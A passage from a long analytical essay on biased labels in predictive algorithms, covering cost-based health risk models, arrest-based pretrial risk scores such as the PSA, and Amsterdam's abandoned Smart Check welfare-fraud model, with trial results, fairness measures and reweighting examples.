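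Avoidable cost includes hospital use, which has its own weaknesses. *Be wary of machine learning, study warns health insurers* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports researchers' warning that models trained on past hospitalizations can entrench existing inequalities in who uses hospitals.

It is much less clear whether practice changed. The 2019 paper describes the new label as a first step and the release of an improved product as a goal. New York's insurance and health regulators told the parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare reported that UnitedHealth welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", although the researchers had never disputed that.

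A year later, a STAT News investigation found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). Milliman tested two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias, but it sells competing software and has an obvious interest in that result.

Much of the research on repairing such models has focused on their inputs instead of what they predict. A 2023 review for AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health-care quality, covered 44 studies of ways to reduce racial disparities from health-care algorithms, and 24 of them removed race or ethnicity as an input. Removing race could not have fixed the cost model, which never used it.

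*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that put the share of large health insurers using AI at 84%. TechTarget lists disease-management programs among the uses. Neither source gives the number of these tools that still predict cost.

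## Arrest as a measure of crime in pretrial risk scores

The hospital that ranked patients by cost had blood tests in its own files, and researchers used them to show that the label was bad and to help replace it. Criminal courts have no comparable data, because nobody keeps a record of every crime. People who build risk scores for the courts therefore use arrests as the measure of crime.

Many American courts use the scores soon after an arrest, when a judge decides how a defendant, who is still legally innocent, will wait for trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, require a cash deposit (bail), add conditions such as monitoring, or order detention. American jails admit more than 10 million people a year after an arrest. Judges usually have only a few minutes for each case, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan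 and Austin, 2021).

### What the scores predict and what judges must decide

One of the most prominent tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that the weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

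In practice, "new criminal activity" means a new arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the PSA in Utah and counted new criminal activity when police arrested or cited a defendant for an offense that can carry jail time. It counted a failure to appear when a court issued a warrant because the defendant had missed a required date.

*Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) describes the judge's task as finding the least restrictive conditions that will bring the defendant to trial and keep the community safe. Judges must therefore assess the risk of flight and serious harm to others, rather than the risk of arrest. State law can add other factors. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, must also consider the defendant's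 ties to the community.

Arrest is both too broad and too narrow as a measure of danger. One Colorado tool counted any new criminal filing as a risk to "public safety", including filings for traffic stops and municipal offenses. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes. A missed court date is also an imprecise measure of flight, since people also miss court because a child is sick or the bus doesn't come.

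Some tools predict only arrests for violent crime. Such arrests are so rare before trial that most predictions of one are wrong. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of people with a violence flag had no new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 98% of people without one. Barabas and colleagues conclude that no current tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. That seems too strong, because by their own figures the flagged group was four times as likely to have such an arrest (8% against 2%). But a judge who reads the flag as a forecast of violence will still be wrong about most of the people flagged.

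The labels also exist only for defendants released before trial, so past judges' decisions shaped the data used to train and test the scores.

### The Partnership on AI's two conditions

In April 2019, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, civil society groups and academic laboratories, published a report on risk assessment in American criminal justice. One chapter, the Partnership on AI's *Requirement 1*, deals with labels. It sets two conditions for a valid tool:

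1. The builders need a method for reweighting and debiasing the training data with second sources of truth.
2. They also need a way to tell whether that correction was valid and successful.

The Partnership knew of no tool whose builders had used such methods.

The chapter suggests the National Crime Victimization Survey as a possible second source for crimes with a victim who saw the offender. In this survey, the federal government asks a sample of households about crimes against them. According to the survey, victims did not report 52% of violent victimizations to police between 2006 and 2010. If police make arrests in fewer than half of the reported cases, very roughly fewer than one in four violent crimes leads to an arrest. The chapter also mentions surveys that ask young people about their own offenses and arrests.

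Such surveys can show that arrests overstate or understate the share of a crime that one group commits. But a household survey doesn't identify which defendants in a court's files committed crimes without getting caught. To correct individual labels, a builder has to assume that the survey's group averages apply to the defendants in the files. The Partnership warned that analysts could easily get this reweighting wrong, so it added the second condition, that statisticians and machine learning researchers agree on a test of whether a correction had worked.

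It also acknowledged evidence that arrests track offending fairly well across demographic groups for some crimes in some places. Even in those cases, it called for builders to do the reweighting openly and show that the correction was small.

Missed court dates are easier to improve as a measure of flight than arrests are as a measure of crime. Courts could record why people miss their dates, separating those who run from those who have no transport, but no court record would reveal the crimes that police never hear about. The Partnership urged policymakers to define and collect data on these reasons, and noted that reminding people of their court dates improves attendance.

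An overwhelming majority of the Partnership's experts thought that courts should not use existing tools to detain anyone without an individual hearing, but the experts disagreed on whether better tools could ever justify doing so. Some opposed the tools because they doubted that anyone had, or could practically collect, enough data to meet the two conditions. Others objected on procedural grounds, which better data would not address.

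The Partnership on AI also set out four baselines against which a government might judge a tool:

- **Absolute fairness.** No system or institution is likely to achieve it.
- **The fairest tool that the available data allow.** A builder can aim for this after choosing a definition of fairness, but in practice it often means ignoring biases that are hard to correct.
- **Current judges and procedures.** A tool passes if it does better than they do, even if it meets no formal definition of fairness.
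- **Other possible reforms.** A tool passes only if it serves the same goals better than alternatives that may be cheaper, easier to introduce or less costly to civil rights.

The people the Partnership consulted generally preferred comparing the tools with other reforms. The report accepted a comparison with current practice where a legislature has already ordered a court to use a tool, or where politics rules out other reforms. Much of the later dispute arises because defenders of the tools tend to compare them with judges, while opponents tend to compare them with other reforms.

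### Two public refusals

In their statement, Barabas and colleagues mainly argued that risk scores built from distorted records will be distorted too, and that "there are no technical fixes for these distortions". They called for other reforms. They sent the statement to an Illinois court commission in June 2019 with 18 signatures, and by July it had 27, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, two of whose directors had signed. Others submitted it in California and Missouri.

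Their clearest evidence is a study in which Black and White Americans used marijuana at similar rates, but Black people were 83% more likely to be arrested for it at age 22 and 235% more likely at 27. They also cite research finding racial disparities in charges, convictions and sentences. Risk scores use these records as inputs as well as labels, so a person whom police stop often can get a worse criminal history and then a higher risk score.

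The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy organization that had promoted risk tools as part of bail reform, reversed its position on February 7, 2020. "We were wrong", it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). It had already opposed using the tools to decide whom to detain, and now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

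The institute gave two main reasons. First, the tools, regardless of brand or scientific quality, draw on data that reflect structural racism, and using the data deepens the inequity. Second, the institute had expected the tools, combined with an end to money bail, to empty jails, and the results were disappointing. Many more people went home before trial in some places, but not in many others, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute attributed the successes to local officials' commitment to jailing fewer people.

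It still opposed money bail that a defendant must pay before release. In its place, it called for police to issue more citations instead of making arrests, courts to hold contested detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and communities to help defendants with needs such as transport and treatment. A longer report that November, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), added that the tools label people "risky" even when they will probably succeed on release.

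### Arrests for violent crime

One possible fix is to train only on arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug offenses, and earlier comparisons had found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matched victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, and the Partnership on AI helped fund the research.

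They used records that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. Unlike a list of arrests, these records also include reported crimes that police did not solve, and they list the offender's race. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The arrest rate is the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offense | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
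|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

A murderer was thus more than twice as likely to be arrested as a rapist. A score trained on violent arrests will underestimate the risk posed by people who tend to commit offenses that police seldom solve. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such a score could lead judges to be too lenient with sex offenders.

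Police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault, the opposite of the pattern for marijuana. Much of the reason was geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a White offender, so the statewide arrest rates for the two groups were 20 percentage points apart.

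Place explains only part of the gap. Most states had smaller gaps, averaging 6 points for simple assault, and some differences remained among offenders handled by the same police agency. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of the offender's race depended on which crimes they included. White offenders were usually more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record crimes differently.

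Suppose that a fifth of released defendants in both Memphis and Nashville commit one simple assault that police hear about. At the recorded arrest rates, about 5% of the Memphis defendants and 11% of the Nashville defendants will get a new arrest. A model trained on both cities would rate people like the Nashville defendants as about twice as dangerous as people like the Memphis defendants. As with the two groups in the disease registry, no one could tell from the arrest labels alone that the true rates are equal.

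Marijuana arrests overstate Black defendants' offending, but scaling down their risk for every offense would make the error larger for robbery and assault in these states. A score that predicts any new arrest combines offenses whose biases run in opposite directions, and the mix varies from city to city. The statement by Barabas and colleagues that Black people are more likely to face arrest for the same conduct is therefore too general, though this finding does little to support using arrest as a label.

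Arrest rates differ in the FBI records, but Fogliato and colleagues explain why the records are not enough to correct a risk score. The records leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimizations. They seldom give the reason a reported crime did not lead to an arrest. They also lack a code identifying the same offender across incidents, whereas a re-arrest label covers one person over time. Most offenders commit a few crimes a year, but a small group commits more than a hundred, with a low chance of arrest for each. An average arrest rate per crime therefore cannot be converted into the chance that a given defendant offended.

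Surveys in which people report their own crimes do follow individuals, but most cover young people in particular places. The researchers still recommend combining such sources with police records. They claim only that correction is impossible with police records alone.

### The case for keeping the scores

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin wrote their paper as a reply to the Pretrial Justice Institute. The paper grew out of an open letter that 19 other scholars endorsed. The three accept that people should stop using the tools if the evidence supports concerns about accuracy and racial bias and nobody can fix the problems, but they argue that the evidence does not support those concerns.

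They point out that judges will assess risk with or without a tool. State laws and bail schedules require them to consider some combination of charges, criminal history, missed court dates and community ties. Without a score, a judge reads the same biased records in a few minutes and weighs them in a way nobody can inspect, whereas the PSA's weights are public. Decades of research in other fields have also found that statistical predictions are more accurate than unaided human judgment.

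A published formula is easier to correct than a judge's habits. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a page on the tool's own website, describes a 2023 study that shortened the period of criminal history used in the score for new arrests. The revised score classified fewer Black defendants as high-risk and predicted new arrests as well as before.

Studies of the tools' accuracy have also produced figures that defense lawyers can cite when they argue for release. The studies show that most people return to court without a new arrest, and that typically no more than 1% to 3% have a new arrest for violence.

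In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) respond directly to the arrest problem. They say that the PSA uses past convictions, not past arrests, and that the use of new arrests is a flaw in how researchers study the tools, not in the tools themselves. They recommend testing the scores against other measures of crime. Their point about the inputs is fair, but the target is still arrest. The scale is named "new criminal arrest" on the PSA's own website. Testing it against convictions or filed charges would help with wrongful and trivial arrests but would still miss everyone the police never caught.

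In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), Arnold Ventures agreed with the principles of the Partnership's report and said it had published the PSA's formula, paid for research and stressed judges' discretion. The foundation's stated aim is to reduce the number of people in jail. It described bail schedules, which set the price of release according to the charge, as an unfair practice that validated scores could help replace.

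The fact that judges use the same records is a strong argument against removing the score and changing nothing else. It is a weaker argument against the Pretrial Justice Institute, which wanted courts to predict danger in fewer cases. It also does not show that a score predicts crime more accurately than judges do. Comparing the two by how well they predict arrests favors the score, because its builders trained it to predict arrests, while the judges may have been trying to assess something else.

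### Scores compared with judges

The most influential comparison, a 2018 study of New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues, largely avoids this difficulty because it mainly measures missed court dates, which do not depend on where police patrol. New York law required judges to consider only flight risk. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what would happen if strict judges released more people. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

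Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A machine learning model could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures, while also reducing racial disparities. These results come from simulations with a research model more complex than the PSA, and the simulations did not test whether judges would follow the model.

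Later studies make the advantage look less general. Rambachan, using the same New York data, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's where those mistakes occur improved the results, but replacing all their decisions had ambiguous results that depended on how one values release and detention. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that some judges are systematically stricter than others in similar cases, so a score's performance will depend partly on which judges use it.

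Before-and-after studies of courts tend to favor the tools. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the release rate for felony defendants rose from 72% to 81% after reforms that included the PSA, and the share without a new arrest stayed at about 83%. But the reforms also reduced the use of money bail. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change in release conditions came at the first hearing, before anyone had completed a PSA. The researchers suggested that the tool had changed the local culture, which is possible, but the scores themselves could not have guided those decisions.

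Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were about 37% lower where courts used risk tools, and that reoffending was slightly lower. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found smaller racial disparities in detention where judges followed the recommendations more often. It estimates that judges who rarely follow the recommendations could release more people with no effect on public safety.

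### Two randomized trials

Randomized trials separate the effect of a score from the effects of other reforms. In Dane County, court officials saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The Utah trial covered first arrests in four counties, where judges made the initial decision from paper files without a hearing.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
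|---|---|---|
| Dane County: released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Dane County: new arrest before the case ended | 27% | 28% |
| Utah: released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Utah: new arrest within two years | about 16% | about 17% |

The Dane County release rates come from interim data on 1,891 cases, and the Utah arrest rates are calculated from separate rates for each combination of decision and recommendation.

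In Dane County, the score changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for new criminal activity, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the interim data and found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the official, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

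In Utah, the recommendations were much more lenient than the judges' decisions. When judges saw the score, the share of defendants released without cash bail rose by about five percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The small difference in arrests could easily be chance. This is the best evidence here that a score can reduce the use of cash bail, but judges who saw the score still imposed cash bail in about 70% of the cases where it recommended release. "Release" here means only that the judge required no money, and some defendants stayed in jail for other reasons.

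Random assignment also reduces some of the problems with using arrest as a label. The same police forces cover both groups in a trial, so if showing judges a score caused much more crime, arrests should be higher in the group whose judges saw it, even though police miss most crimes. A trial can therefore give a fair idea of how a score affects overall crime without a separate measure of crime. It cannot show that a Memphis defendant and a Nashville defendant with the same score are equally dangerous, and bias in arrests still affects comparisons between racial groups.

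Better labels might not have helped much in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. They think this and the PSA's weak ability to sort defendants there probably explain the lack of results, though they aren't certain. Imai and colleagues note more generally that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released without bail, while a judge needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. Some high-risk people would offend with or without bail, and bail could make some people's behavior worse.

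### American courts in 2025 and 2026

Courts kept using the scores after the refusals of 2019 and 2020. The European Union has banned some forms of individual crime prediction, but Imai and colleagues reported in June 2026 that dozens of American jurisdictions were giving judges the PSA.

Local tests continue to find uneven accuracy. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examined the tool in a South Dakota county and found it poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests. The tool predicted both more accurately for White people than for Native Americans. Desmarais belonged to Policy Research Associates when she defended the tools in 2021, so hostility to risk assessment is unlikely to explain the result.

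One alternative reform is a rule for a whole class of charges, which a legislature or court can make without predicting which defendants the police will arrest again. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, agreed in a 2019 settlement to a cashless bail policy for misdemeanors, after a finding that its cash bail system worsened poverty without "meaningfully" promoting public safety. A ruling in October 2026 left the policy in place (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

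## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: corrected, piloted and dropped

Courts never learn about most of the crimes that their risk scores are meant to predict. A welfare office can find out more, because it can ask an applicant for bank statements or visit their home. But somebody has to judge whether an application looks suspicious enough to justify these checks, and Amsterdam trained a model on such judgments. The city found that the model was biased against foreigners, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it.

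In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. An investigation can delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises Amsterdam on welfare policy, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

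In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find faulty applications in a higher share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

Officials also wanted to avoid repeating Rotterdam's mistakes. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. The labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included unintentional violations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that Rotterdam had written code to test the model for bias and never used it. The city evaluated the model and found it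 only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. Rotterdam put it on hold in 2021.

### What the model learned to predict

Smart Check used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

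The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

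Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects more broadly that no reliable record of welfare fraud exists, so governments use honest mistakes on forms as a proxy for it. This objection applies fully to Rotterdam's fraud label but less to Smart Check, because Amsterdam wanted to find incorrect applications whatever the motive. But an application labelled "investigation worthy" isn't necessarily incorrect, and the label depends on what a particular employee considers worth pursuing.

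The training cases were also unrepresentative, because they included only people the city had already decided to investigate. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The celiac model had the same problem, because it was trained only on tested patients.

### Which wrong flags to count

The city wanted Smart Check to treat groups equally and chose to measure this by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by everyone in the group. A model that wrongly flags 10 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men meets this standard. The city reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally.

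The city decided against using the false discovery rate, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged. When this rate is equal across groups, a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. The city considered the rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable people.

Lighthouse Reports calculated both measures, and two others, for the first version of the model.

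| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were wrong more often.

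A short formula shows why the measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, d the share of those people whom the model flags, and f the false discovery rate. The model correctly flags a share pd of the group, and for every correct flag there are f / (1 − f) wrong ones, so

false positive share = p × d × f / (1 − f).

If p differs between two groups, their false positive shares can be equal only if d or f differs too. A city could equalize both the false positive share and the false discovery rate if it accepted missing a larger share of the faulty applications in one group than in the other. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it describes a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

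The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both rates are far above 7%, so these data, like the training cases, contained a high share of suspicious applications. If d and f had each been the same for both groups, the model would still have wrongly flagged a 27% larger share of the non-Dutch group. The actual gap was 29%, so the bias by the city's measure was about as large as the difference in how often city employees had judged each group worth investigating. Non-Dutch applicants may have submitted more faulty applications, or employees may have judged them more harshly.

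### The first model and its correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

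The city applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing a model. Unlike the first model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team knew the project would end unless they could correct the bias, so they tried reweighting, a three-step form of debiasing that changes how much each training case counts.

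1. Sort the training cases into four sets, by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by label (worthy of investigation or not).
2. Give more weight to Western cases labeled worthy and non-Western cases labeled not worthy, and less weight to the other two sets.
3. Train the model again, multiplying the penalty for each wrong prediction by the weight of the case.

A common formula sets each weight to the number of cases a set would contain if nationality and label were unrelated, divided by the number it does contain. If 300 of 600 Western cases and 260 of 400 non-Western cases are labeled worthy, the overall rate is 56%. At that rate, there would be 336 worthy Western cases and 224 worthy non-Western ones, so the weights for these sets are 336/300 = 1.12 and 224/260 = 0.86. The cases labeled not worthy get weights of 0.88 if they are Western and 1.26 if they are non-Western. After weighting,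 56% of each group counts as worthy, so the model is less likely to learn to treat signs of a foreign background as signs of a faulty application.

Reweighting removes a difference between groups from the training data without correcting any individual label. This helps if the difference came from prejudiced caseworkers and does harm if it was real. As with the two groups in the disease registry, the labels alone cannot show which is true.

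The correction worked by the city's measure. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, whom the first model had wrongly flagged less often.

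### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, gives April to July. An investigator first checked whether each flagged application deserved a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

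The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main purpose, since the number of investigations mostly rose and the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was barely different from when caseworkers did the flagging.

That last comparison is uncertain because the published accounts disagree about the pilot's design. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison is with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

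In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias".

### What went wrong

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7% of real applications do, and that applications of each kind look the same in both settings. For each application worth investigating, there is one that is not in the training data, but there are about thirteen among real applications. A score of 0.56 that corresponded to a 56% chance of deserving investigation in the training data would then correspond to only about a 9% chance among real applications. To flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed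 a threshold of about 0.94.

Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations and, if the model ranked applications reasonably well, investigators would have found something in a larger share of them. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how well Smart Check could have worked with a better threshold.

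The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The change from past investigations to ordinary applicants could have caused it, since a correction calculated on one population may not work on another. The cutoff could also have contributed, because gaps between groups usually vary with it. Lighthouse Reports had results at only one cutoff and considers it hard to say why the model got worse.

The gap may also be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% nearly one time in five, or about one time in twenty if the model wrongly flagged a fifth of all applicants.

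The model failed the pilot by the fairness measure the city had chosen, so the choice of measure can't explain the reversal. That choice does help explain the correction's side effects, such as the wider gap in false discovery rates. The worse results for parents came from correcting for nationality alone.

The label affects all the fairness results, because city employees also decided which flags were wrong. A steady prejudice among them would not by itself make the bias change direction between the two tests. But if they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and both the caseworkers and the piloted model would appear biased against Dutch people, as the city found. The caseworkers and the model may really have been harder on Dutch applicants, but the results cannot rule out prejudice in the labels as the explanation.

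Two investigators could judge the same applications without seeing the score or each other's verdicts, which would be one way to find out how subjective the label was. Lighthouse Reports describes no such test. Without one, the evidence can show that the label was doubtful but not how much of the failure the label caused.

The reporters' data have other limits. They had the model, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so they wrote tests that the city ran for them. The city gave them totals for each of eight groupings separately, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, so the data cannot show whether the model treated migrant women worse than migrant men. The reporters also had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for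 the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report. The reporters considered the differences too small to change the substance of the findings.

### The argument over stopping

Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check, and others who built it wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model, though he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. The city ended the project before trying an obvious repair, raising the threshold, which supports their case. But more testing would have meant investigating more real applicants, and a higher threshold would not have made the label any less subjective.

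The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and advocates, had wanted the city to stop much earlier. It first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021, and its objections led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022, before the first model's results came in, the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's input as valuable, but its summary omits the council's call to end the project.

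Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought it was wrong to use past data to judge future behavior that "fundamentally you cannot predict". This objection doesn't quite fit Smart Check, which screened submitted applications that investigators could check. His warning about reweighting was better founded. He told the city that correcting for migration background could leave biases against narrower groups, such as migrant women, that would be hard to detect. The reporters could not test that example, but the worse results for parents show that correcting one bias can aggravate another.

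Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city itself had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human employees. This is a fair criticism of a city that drops a biased model and does nothing about its caseworkers' bias, but it gives the city little reason to choose the model, which in the pilot had the same kinds of bias and was no more reliable at finding faulty applications. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so.

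### What the city did next

Caseworkers took over the screening again. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. When asked in 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, Bodaar answered "Niente, zero, nada." The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and still contains the city's earlier claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

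The city rejected this use of AI but not algorithms in general. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to its audit office a month before the pilot officially ended, called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. The executive argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect, and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. Others want to go further. Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

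The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes two planned changes. Dutch law treats any failure to report required information as fraud, and the city planned to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. It also planned to carry out random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

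Random checks would show how many faulty applications come from people nobody suspects. The 3,400 past investigations could not show this because suspicion determined whom the city examined. Random checks would still be only a partial second source of truth. If investigators judge some groups more harshly, the results will contain the same bias unless the city also has investigators record specific facts, such as an undeclared bank account, instead of an overall verdict.

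## Child-welfare risk scores and outcomes changed by past decisions

Amsterdam had reason to doubt whether its employees had judged past applications fairly. Child-welfare agencies have the further problem that investigating a family often changes what happens to it afterwards, and those later events become the label.

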